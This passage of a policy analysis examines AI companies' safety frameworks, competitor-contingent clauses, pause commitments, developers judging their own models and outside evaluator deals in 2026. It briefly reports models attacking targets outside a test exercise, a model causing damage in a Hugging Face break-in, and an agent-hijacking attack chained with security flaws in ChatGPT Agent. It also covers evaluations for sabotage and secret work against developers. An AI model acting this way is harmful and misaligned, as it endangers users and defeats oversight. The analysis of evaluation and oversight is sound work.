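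The 30-day deadline can let a company release a model before explaining a rule change. If OpenAI had changed the legal document on 18 August, it could have waited until 17 September to publish its reasons, two weeks after Astra's release. The rule still provides some protection, because the document's highest level for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as the Critical level in the *Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI weakened the framework's definition, the old one would remain in the legal document until the company changed that too and explained why. However, the legal document requires OpenAI only to withhold a model whose remaining risk is too high, not to halt development.

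### Clauses tied to competitors

A company can also relax its safeguards without revising its framework, if the framework already allows it to take competitors' conduct into account.

Google DeepMind has the clearest current example. When a model reaches a level at which people could misuse it to cause serious harm, the company considers which similar models are already available. If those models have few safeguards, the company says "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Under a similar clause on security, Google DeepMind may consider its protection of a model's weights adequate if it matches or exceeds "the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities". The company does not specify whether it would use the best-protected or the worst-protected of those models for comparison.

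The clause about similar models does not apply to models that could speed up AI research. This exception makes sense because a model that automates research inside Google could be dangerous even if other companies sell similar models.

Other companies have used different wording:

- OpenAI's framework "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors", according to a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute.
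- Anthropic, in an earlier version quoted by Stelling and colleagues, reasoned that if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", so it might lower its own. The institute reports that Anthropic now makes even its consideration of a pause depend on competitors.
- Meta still asks, for part of its "critical" level, whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. A model is less likely to do so if a competitor's model already helps people carry it out.
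- xAI has no such clause in its June 2026 framework.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for one company at one moment, but two companies can each use it to justify going without safeguards because the other does. Suppose they have equally capable models, and the annual chance of an attack is 5 in 10,000 if either model lacks safeguards, but zero if both have them. If the first company sells its model without safeguards, the second adds no risk by doing the same, because attackers already have what they need. The first company can then cite the second's model to justify continuing without safeguards, so the risk stays at 5 in 10,000 even though the two companies could eliminate it together.

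The result is worse when the risks are separate, as with accidents inside each company. Suppose three firms accept annual risks of 1, 2 and 5 in 10,000. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is almost exactly their sum, 8 in 10,000. If each firm's rules let it accept as much risk as its most reckless rival, the first two firms can go up to 5 in 10,000, and the sum can rise to 15 in 10,000 without any firm breaking its rules.

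A newcomer could raise the total risk far more. If a fourth firm accepts a risk of 20 in 10,000 and the others stay at their original levels, the total is 28 in 10,000. If the others all rise to match the newcomer, it is 80. Requiring each firm to stay slightly safer than the rival it cites would hardly help, because in the three-firm example, levels of 4.9, 4.9 and 5 still add up to 14.8.

This is a worst case, because a clause that permits more risk doesn't force a company to accept it, and Google DeepMind treats competitors' models as one consideration among several. The sum also overstates the risk when attackers would choose the least protected model, because then the company that made it determines most of the risk whatever the others do. The clauses are therefore easier to defend for misuse of a model already on sale than for theft or loss of control, where each company adds its own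 risk.

### The charge of moving goalposts

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". One wrote that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its rules and that Meta had also backslid.

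The index's summary makes one criticism sound broader than it was. It says "reviewers" thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but in the detailed findings those words come from a single reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. Axios, reporting the charge, cautions that prominent members of the panel share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. But the central example, Anthropic's removal of its unilateral pause, doesn't depend on the panel's opinion, since Stelling and colleagues also record it.

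One defence of the companies is that they wrote their early rules before they knew how to write good ones. The evidence for this includes xAI's example limits and the tests that OpenAI had to retire because its newer models scored too well. Stelling and colleagues accept that some changes may correct poorly calibrated commitments. They also point out that a company might simplify its public document while making its internal procedures stricter.

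This defence works better for thresholds than for promises to pause. A company can learn that a virology test is too easy, or that a certain score doesn't indicate danger. It is harder to imagine an experiment showing that a company shouldn't pause when it cannot make a model safe.

The argument against a unilateral pause is that if one careful company stops, its customers, investors and researchers may move to a less careful one, which would then set the pace. Google DeepMind similarly says that some of its safeguards would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Stelling and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, has also warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards.

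This argument is stronger the safer the company making it. In the three-firm example, if the firm with a risk of 1 in 10,000 pauses, the other two still have a combined risk of 7 in 10,000. The pause increases total risk if their combined risk rises by more than 1, or about 14%, which could plausibly happen if they take over the first firm's business. If the firm with a risk of 5 pauses instead, the others' combined risk would have to rise from 3 to more than 8 for the pause to increase total risk. But any company can believe that it is the safest, and without a shared measure of risk, nobody can show that it is wrong.

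A brief pause also sets a company back less than a long one. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026 and still released Astra early the next month. This shows that a leading company can stop briefly without waiting for an agreement, but it is little evidence about a pause of six months or a year.

Before the index came out in July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But the institute notes that all three wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. They did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. Until someone defines these terms, a company that replaces a unilateral pause commitment with a conditional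 one is giving up a promise it could keep alone for one that depends on other companies.

### Telling learning from weakening

A change log is the easiest way to help outsiders judge a revision. It should list each change separately, because companies often tighten some rules and loosen others in the same document. xAI's August 2025 revision, for example, added a usable limit but removed outside testing. A general statement that the company had "updated its approach" would have been accurate, but readers would not have learned about either change from it.

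The log could also show how the old and new rules would each apply to the company's latest model. If both lead to the same decision, the change may only be a clarification. If the old rule would have stopped a release that the new one allows, readers would know to examine the explanation for that change most closely.

The direction of a company's rule changes over time is also evidence of whether it made them in good faith. If honest learning were equally likely to tighten or loosen a rule, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that five independent changes would all loosen it. Early rules may have been too strict, so repeated loosening wouldn't prove bad faith. But the company should be able to show evidence for each of the five changes that the rule was too strict.

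A notice period would give outsiders a chance to object before a change took effect. It should apply only to changes that loosen a rule. A company that discovers a new danger needs to tighten its rules at once, as OpenAI did with its test environments after the July break-in. Companies would be tempted to call most of their edits clarifications, so they should not be the only ones who decide which changes count as loosening.

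Outside approval would address that problem, and it would be the largest departure from current practice. Anthropic and OpenAI already submit some changes to board-level bodies. Members of these bodies may be more independent than the executives who want to release a model, but they are still part of the company's governance. The requirement for outside approval could cover only changes that loosen a safeguard or remove a promise to stop, leaving companies free to improve their tests without permission.

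Stelling and colleagues warn that unexplained changes are especially hard to interpret when they come close to an important release. Fixing the rules for each model would be more practical than banning changes for, say, the two months before a release, because leading companies now release models so often that a ban would rarely let them change anything. A company could revise its framework at any time, but it would judge a model under the version in force when the model first set off an alert, unless the new version was stricter. For Astra, that would have meant the April 2025 framework, including its halt to further development.

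## Whether a developer should judge its own model

Courts have long followed the rule that nobody should be a judge in their own case. The Roman emperor Justinian's law code includes it, and the US Supreme Court still cites it. One reason for the rule is that a judge who stands to gain from a verdict is more likely to get it wrong. The other is that even when such a judge gets the verdict right, other people have little reason to believe it.

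*Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012), an essay on the limits of the rule, quotes classic statements of both reasons. James Madison, the future US president, wrote that a man's interest in his own cause would "certainly bias his judgment". The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that even someone fit to judge his own dispute shouldn't do so, because fairness would then require letting his opponent judge it too. Hobbes also wrote that "no man can be obliged to trust" an arbitrator who stands to profit from the result.

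In *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others* (1852), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned a decision by Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, because he had ruled in favour of a canal company in which he owned a large shareholding. Cottenham said he had forgotten about the shares, according to the New Law Journal. Lord Campbell declared that "no one can suppose" they had influenced Cottenham in the slightest, but he told the lower courts to avoid even the appearance of such an influence.

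An AI company can reduce bias in judging its own model by hiring careful people and listening to them. But this doesn't solve the problem of getting outsiders to accept its judgment, because they would still have to take the company's word that it had done so.

Vermeule calls the rule that no one should judge their own case a "misleading half-truth". In many places, legislators draw their own electoral districts and set their own salaries, and government agencies write rules, prosecute violations and judge the cases. Sometimes no impartial judge exists, or the one available would know too little, lack independence in some other way, or discourage people from doing their jobs well. Critics who object that AI developers judge their own case therefore also have to show that someone else could do it and that the result would be better overall.

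### What a developer stands to gain

A developer that releases a model earns revenue from it and has something to show investors. If it holds the model back, a rival may take its customers and its best researchers. These interests would affect its decision about whether to release the model even if the developer estimated every risk perfectly.

Suppose a release is worth $2 billion to the company and another $2 billion to its customers. A catastrophic accident would cause $500 billion in damage, but the company could lose at most $100 billion before going bankrupt. On average, the company gains from the release if the chance of an accident is below 2% (2 divided by 100), while the public, including the company, gains only if it is below 0.8% (4 divided by 500). If the true chance is 1%, a company that estimates it without bias would still expect to profit from releasing a model that the public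 should want it to withhold.

Bias in the estimate makes this worse, and it can enter through each of the company's four roles. When writing thresholds, a company may prefer a vague word to a number that could later prevent a release. When testing, it may stop looking for better ways to draw out a dangerous ability once the score is reassuringly low. When interpreting results, it may read ambiguous ones in its own favor, and when reporting them, it may leave out unfavorable ones.

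Errors in the first three roles compound. The company holds back a dangerous model only if the threshold covers the danger, the tests reveal it and the judges read the results correctly. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the company catches the model 73% of the time. If self-interest lowers each figure to 80%, the rate falls to 51%. Putting an unbiased outsider in charge of the final judgement alone would raise it only to about 58%, because the outsider would still apply the company's threshold to the company's tests.

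Whether outsiders can accept a developer's judgement of its own model depends largely on whether the developer is running tests, setting risk thresholds or making the final decision. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat a test, so they don't have to take the developer's word for the score. They can read a published threshold and object to it, but they have little reason to accept a limit on their own risk from a company that profits when the limit is loose. The final decision is the hardest to accept because it is based on evidence that only insiders have seen. The company's report can't make up for this if the same insiders decide what goes into it.

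Developers can have reasons to judge their own models harshly as well as leniently. Announcing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability, which may please investors and some customers. Outsiders therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that every model is somewhat more dangerous than its developer claims.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In American aircraft certification, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the judging. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new design, but for more than 50 years it has delegated some of that work to the industry. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted as the FAA's "authorised representatives" while Boeing paid and supervised them.

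Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks. In an internal Boeing survey that month, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

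In a flight simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the condition "catastrophic". When it released its findings, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. Several authorised representatives knew about the simulator result, but none of them told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

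The representatives' decisions also affected how closely the FAA looked. In 2013, one of them approved a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff feared that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing lawyer later told the committee that the team had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the same record, Boeing would use that name only internally.

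Other official investigators reached similar conclusions. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's set-up did "not ensure" that the representatives were "adequately independent". Staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times while the agency was recertifying the aircraft after the crashes.

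An AI developer under the Seoul commitments has more control over its own certification than Boeing had.

| Role | Boeing 737 MAX | AI developer under the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The government, in public regulations | The developer |
| Testing | Mostly Boeing | The developer |
| Judging the result | Boeing employees acting for the FAA on most tasks, with the FAA issuing the certificate | The developer |
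| Reporting compliance | Boeing, to the FAA | The developer, to the public |

The comparison with Boeing fits best where staff had to interpret the rules. When a representative questioned MCAS's ability to activate repeatedly, Boeing reviewed the concern, found "no real requirement violation" and made only minor adjustments. An AI company could respond the same way to a danger its framework doesn't mention. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", which delayed its public safety report. This also resembles Boeing's description of MCAS, since both companies chose a label that affected how much scrutiny their product got.

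But Boeing had to satisfy a public standard, and the FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft. If employees under those constraints still failed to pass on vital information, there is less reason to rely on employees of a company that answers to no regulator and writes its own standard.

The crashes are also a warning about outside judges. The House committee found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own experts to support Boeing's business interests. In a survey of FAA safety staff, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". An outside judge who relies on a company for information, or wants to please it, may add little beyond reassurance.

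Delegation can coexist with a very good safety record, so one disaster does not prove that it is always dangerous. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, and airlines in the United States had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. But delegation may be this safe only where engineers have a common standard and decades of accidents to learn from, which AI developers lack.

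The design of the delegation also seems to matter. The representatives could be company employees under either system, but under the older one they dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA, whereas under the newer one Boeing appointed them and its managers stood between them and the agency. The newer system therefore gave them more to fear from the company than from the regulator. An engineer who had worked under both told the Seattle Times that, under the older one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would.

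### Sunak's warning about homework

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, noted in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (26 October 2023) that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it, and said "we should not rely on them marking their own homework". His government announced the Seoul commitments seven months later.

He gave reasons of both kinds. He said developers might get the answer wrong, because they don't always fully understand what their models could become capable of and they compete to build the best ones quickest. He also said that only nation states have the "power and legitimacy" to keep their people safe, which would be a reason even if developers never made a mistake.

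Sunak wanted the government to test models too. He announced the world's first AI Safety Institute but promised not to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. A week later, at Bletchley Park, he said that companies being the only ones to test their models "must change", according to City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*. He announced an agreement for governments and companies to test new models together before release.

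These plans dealt with who tests a model, but left the company to decide what to do about the results. The Seoul commitments did the same, and the companies also promised to set the criteria for judging their own models. One expert, quoted by the Science Media Centre in response to the October speech, had already complained that Sunak "seems content" to let companies go on marking their own work.

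In Sunak's defence, a government can't judge a model competently until it has people who can test one, and Britain built that capacity before almost anyone else. But it had to rely on companies to cooperate, and most were slow to give the institute the early access they had promised at Bletchley.

### Countries that host no signatory

Sunak's argument about legitimacy applies to every country, including those with no AI industry. He said in the same speech that AI "does not respect borders". If someone in one country used a model to make a contagious pathogen, people in every other country would be at risk, whether or not their governments had spoken to the developer.

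The Seoul commitments give a role to companies' home governments, but the signatories all come from six countries, and about three-quarters of the world's people live elsewhere. Britain brokered the pledge but is not a home government under it, because Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to an American company. Britain still has influence through its testing institute and its relations with the companies, but Kenya or Peru would find such influence harder to gain.

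A company may ask any government it trusts for advice on its thresholds, but a government that isn't asked has no way to insist on being consulted. Hobbes's point about fairness implies that if a home government deserves a say because its citizens bear some of the risk, so does any other government whose citizens bear the same risk.

Home governments alone would not be enough to represent everyone, because they have reasons to put their own citizens first. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If an accident endangered everyone equally, a US government that counted only American deaths would count about one in 25, and might tolerate a risk 25 times as high as one that counted them all. Home governments also want the investment and tax revenue that AI companies bring. In the speech in which he warned against relying on AI companies to mark their own homework, Sunak boasted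 that leading AI companies were choosing Britain for their European headquarters.

Aviation has had this problem too. Both 737 MAX crashes happened abroad, and only eight of the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight were US citizens. Two months after that crash, the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told foreign aviation authorities, "We've had one fatality." His figure was accurate for American airlines over ten years, but it excluded the 346 people recently killed in the two crashes, on aircraft the FAA had certified.

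Countries can protect themselves from foreign aircraft to some extent. The European Union barred Lion Air, the Indonesian airline involved in the first crash, from flying to its member states between 2007 and 2016. A country could also ban a foreign AI model, but the ban would not stop someone abroad from using the model to attack computers in that country's hospitals.

A home government can go further and overrule a developer's decision to release a model. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended, citing national security, within days of Anthropic's public release of the model in June 2026. The department used its power over exports, which is separate from the Seoul commitments. No foreign government had the power to issue or lift such an order, so only the US government's view of its own security counted.

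It would be impractical to let nearly two hundred governments each veto every model. Many of them want their citizens to have the benefits of AI, and some might use what they learned about a model's dangers to build weapons. Even without a veto, a government could reasonably ask for a say in how much harm counts as intolerable, and for a warning when a developer finds that a model has crossed a threshold for a danger that could spread across borders. The shared thresholds that ministers promised at Seoul could give it that say, if governments ever agree on them.

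### The case for letting developers decide

Developers know their models best. They chose the training data and have seen the models fail in ways that nobody has published. An outside evaluator with a few weeks of access understands the model less, so they will make more good-faith mistakes and may miss problems that one of the developer's engineers would notice quickly.

Developers' superior knowledge of their models is a good reason for them to test the models and explain the results, but courts hear from experts every day without letting them decide the case. London's college of physicians presumably knew more about medicine than the judges in *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610), but the judges held that the college could not be both judge and party when it punished unlicensed practitioners. Superior knowledge also makes it easier to withhold something important, as when the people who knew about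 the ten-second simulator test did not tell the FAA.

Skilled outside evaluators are also scarce. The law has an exception for a similar problem, the "rule of necessity", which a court once summarised as "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) explains that a judge with an interest in a case may hear it if virtually every other available judge has the same interest and nobody could otherwise decide it.

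METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute have all tested leading AI models, so developers aren't the only possible judges, even if these groups couldn't handle every release. They could concentrate on the most dangerous models and leave routine updates to the developers. The FAA meant to work this way, delegating low-risk and well-understood designs while staying directly involved in new or safety-critical ones. This didn't work for MCAS, partly because Boeing had avoided presenting the software as new. An outsider would therefore need to decide which models count as routine.

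A third argument is that disclosure can be dangerous. A detailed account of how a model helps someone make a weapon might help them more than the model does, and a full description of a company's security would be useful to thieves. Wang and colleagues add that companies may lack the authority to publish information they have shared with governments or other companies. These are reasons not to publish the evidence, but a company can still show it to a few people with security clearance on its own premises, as governments do with other secrets. Keeping the group small would limit the risk of leaks. The public would have to trust that group, but its members, unlike the company, would not profit from the model's release.

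Vermeule's point about motivation suggests another difficulty with outside judgment, a serious one that critics of self-assessment tend to overlook. If an outsider could use a company's test results to block a release, the company would have a reason not to look very hard for dangers, whereas a company that makes its own decisions can investigate freely. An outside judge could reduce this problem by choosing some of the tests and treating a missing test as a bad sign, but it would be hard to make the company's staff as curious as they might have been otherwise.

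The outside judge might also have its own interests. Before Fable 5, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. A government that wants to buy a model, or has quarrelled with its maker, is not obviously a neutral judge of the model's safety. Vermeule notes that in the hardest cases, preventing one decision-maker from serving its own interests lets another serve its own. This counts against letting a single home government decide, but it doesn't show that the developer would be more neutral.

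Developers can also point to decisions they made against their own interests. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating even though the evidence left room for doubt, and it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic did not offer its Mythos model to the general public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and it could write working exploits for them, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

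These decisions are evidence that developers do not always find a reason to release. They are weaker evidence of how often developers decide correctly, because a company that holds back a dangerous model can announce it, while one that wrongly convinces itself to release a model may never realize its mistake. They also do not ensure that others will accept a developer's judgment of its own model. Lord Cottenham's colleagues did not doubt his honesty, but they still set his decision aside. Even someone who trusts one company's leaders today has no reason to extend that trust to its competitors or its future leaders.

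The best argument for self-judgement is that companies agreed to it. The Seoul commitments quickly brought in companies from several countries, including a Chinese developer that no American or European law could have compelled to join. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and follow similar practices across countries with different legal systems.

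Companies can join a pledge voluntarily and still have an outsider judge them, just as they often agree by contract to let an arbitrator settle their disputes. But fewer companies would probably have signed such a pledge in May 2024, especially if the judge had been close to a rival's government. The value of the wider membership is debatable, since many signatories did not publish the framework they had promised. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company hasn't changed anything. Letting companies judge themselves may have been a reasonable concession to get them to sign, but that doesn't justify leaving the decision with them once others are able to make it.

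## Outside evaluators chosen by the developer

Developers let outsiders check their models. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions to test since GPT-4, and by autumn 2026 a few evaluators were working inside the companies. How far outsiders can correct a developer's bias depends on who chooses them, what they may see and what they may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI made the most detailed arrangements of 2026, but neither announced that its evaluators could stop a release.

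Outside evaluators may test a model before release, review whether a company followed its safety framework, audit a particular claim, or work inside the company as embedded evaluators.

| Form | Who selects | Who pays | Access | Who may publish | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test by a private evaluator | Developer | Varies; METR takes no fee | The model, often for days or weeks | Evaluator, within its contract | Developer |
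| Test by a government institute | Developer, by agreeing to it | Government | The model, sometimes before release | Institute | Developer, unless the government has other legal powers |
| Review of whether the company followed its framework | Developer | Usually the developer | Records the developer supplies | Mostly up to the developer | Developer |
| Audit of a claim | Developer | Varies; METR takes no fee | The company's report and some of its evidence | Varies; some evaluators need approval | Developer |
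| Embedded evaluation | Developer | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR uses its own funds | Internal systems and some staff | Evaluator, after redactions | Developer |

### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

The biology evaluator SecureBio agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before release. NPR reports that it got four and narrowed its assessment to fit. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

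A rushed test can still prove that a model is dangerous, but it is poor evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model has a hidden dangerous ability, and a team testing it has a 10% chance each day of finding it. The team has a 34% chance of finding the ability within four days (1 − 0.9^4) and an 88% chance within 20 days. If the team found nothing in four days, it could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or the test was too short.

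Government institutes can also publish their findings after a model's release. The UK's AI Security Institute published its findings on Astra on 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. In the institute's tests, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. An institute can warn a developer privately before it publishes, but customers and other governments have to decide whether to rely on a model before they can read the results.

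American testing is also voluntary. In May 2026, the government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reported. Officials said these were renegotiated Biden-era agreements. In June, President Trump ordered a broader voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

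Government testers have found problems that developers missed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. At first, CAISI's staff thought nobody could exploit the flaws. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports these findings, so this is a success that the company chose to publicise. CAISI had early access to the product but did its red-teaming on the released version, which suggests that outside testing should continue after release.

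### Reviews of the company's own account

Some outside evaluators check a company's reasoning instead of testing the model from scratch. In 2025, METR reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to assess gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI published a list of METR's recommendations, showing which it had applied and why.

However, the developer chose the question. METR (2025) notes that OpenAI did not ask it whether the models would be dangerous in the hands of someone with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains a model and releases the new weights for others to develop further. A reviewer could find no fault with OpenAI's methods and still think this scenario is the more likely route to disaster.

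METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, including one on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. These reviews let a qualified outsider disagree in public. But the company chooses which claims to defend, and checking its argument leaves the reviewer less time to look for dangers the company left out.

In early 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks the four companies for more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than METR had received in earlier work. An evaluator with access to several companies can notice when one skips a precaution the others consider normal.

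Reviews of whether a company followed its own framework are the least developed form of outside evaluation. When Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed Anthropic's framework, it required outside review only of procedure. A reviewer could confirm that staff had run the tests, written the report and sent it to the right executive, without assessing whether the executive had judged the model correctly. All twelve frameworks in their study scored zero on letting outside findings be published without interference.

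After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI allowed a more thorough inquiry by two METR researchers and one from another non-profit. They had two days on site at first, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. OpenAI then changed the structure, tone and emphasis of their report and removed non-public information, according to *Контроль замість безпеки* by the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, which was relaying a Reuters story. The researchers said the changes left their main conclusions intact, which may well be true, but a company under investigation should not edit the tone of the investigators' report.

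### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI companies to give "employee-like access" to outside teams that could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). He also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the proposal.

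An embedded evaluator could see how the company behaves during training and internal use, which someone who tests a model just before release could not. A model can already do damage at those stages, as one did at Hugging Face.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page with four promises. The first two concern a company's internal controls and an internal team to check that they work. The fourth is to have an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports and ensures the company fixes any problems.

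The third promise commits each company to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will conduct "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording.

This is stronger than the Seoul commitments, which allowed a company to involve no outsiders as long as it disclosed that. But "as intended" makes the company's intention the standard. If a company designs a filter to block 60% of dangerous requests, and it does, an auditor can truthfully report that the filter operates as intended. The accord does not require the auditor to assess whether 60% is enough.

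The accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies said they would meet to develop standards. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The accord's one-page text confirms her main point. The accreditation she recommends deserves more suspicion, because it would favour firms like hers that sell AI audits, and because experience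 of auditing companies' security controls does not show that a firm can tell whether a model is hiding an ability.

### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should fund them.

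The terms were still in dispute three weeks later. People familiar with the talks told Reuters, for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to be able to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text.

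On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.

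METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and don't need approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR was the only evaluator with the highest level of access when it moved in. Accenture, which Anthropic had announced first and was paying, therefore had less access.

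OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows the terms of these agreements alongside Anthropic's. Most of the information on OpenAI's terms comes from the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length.

| Evaluator and developer | Task | Main limits on access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
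| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review one chapter of a risk report | One topic | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; selected models and approved staff | Redaction of confidential evidence; OpenAI or other evidence must confirm what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run | Redaction of confidential information |
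| Transluce at OpenAI | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models and approved staff | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings and help debug training | Not specified in detail | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. An employee can usually talk to any colleague, but Apollo can talk freely only to those OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, on access to employees' messages: "Nobody has access to internal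 Slack." METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour but got a single training run.

OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027, with broader access. But Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, apparently over sharing information in work with outsiders. He may have a grievance about this, but he also knows how the company treated its investigators. Employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate to speak frankly to Apollo, even if they are on the approved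 list. Mother Jones was also critical, and it disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

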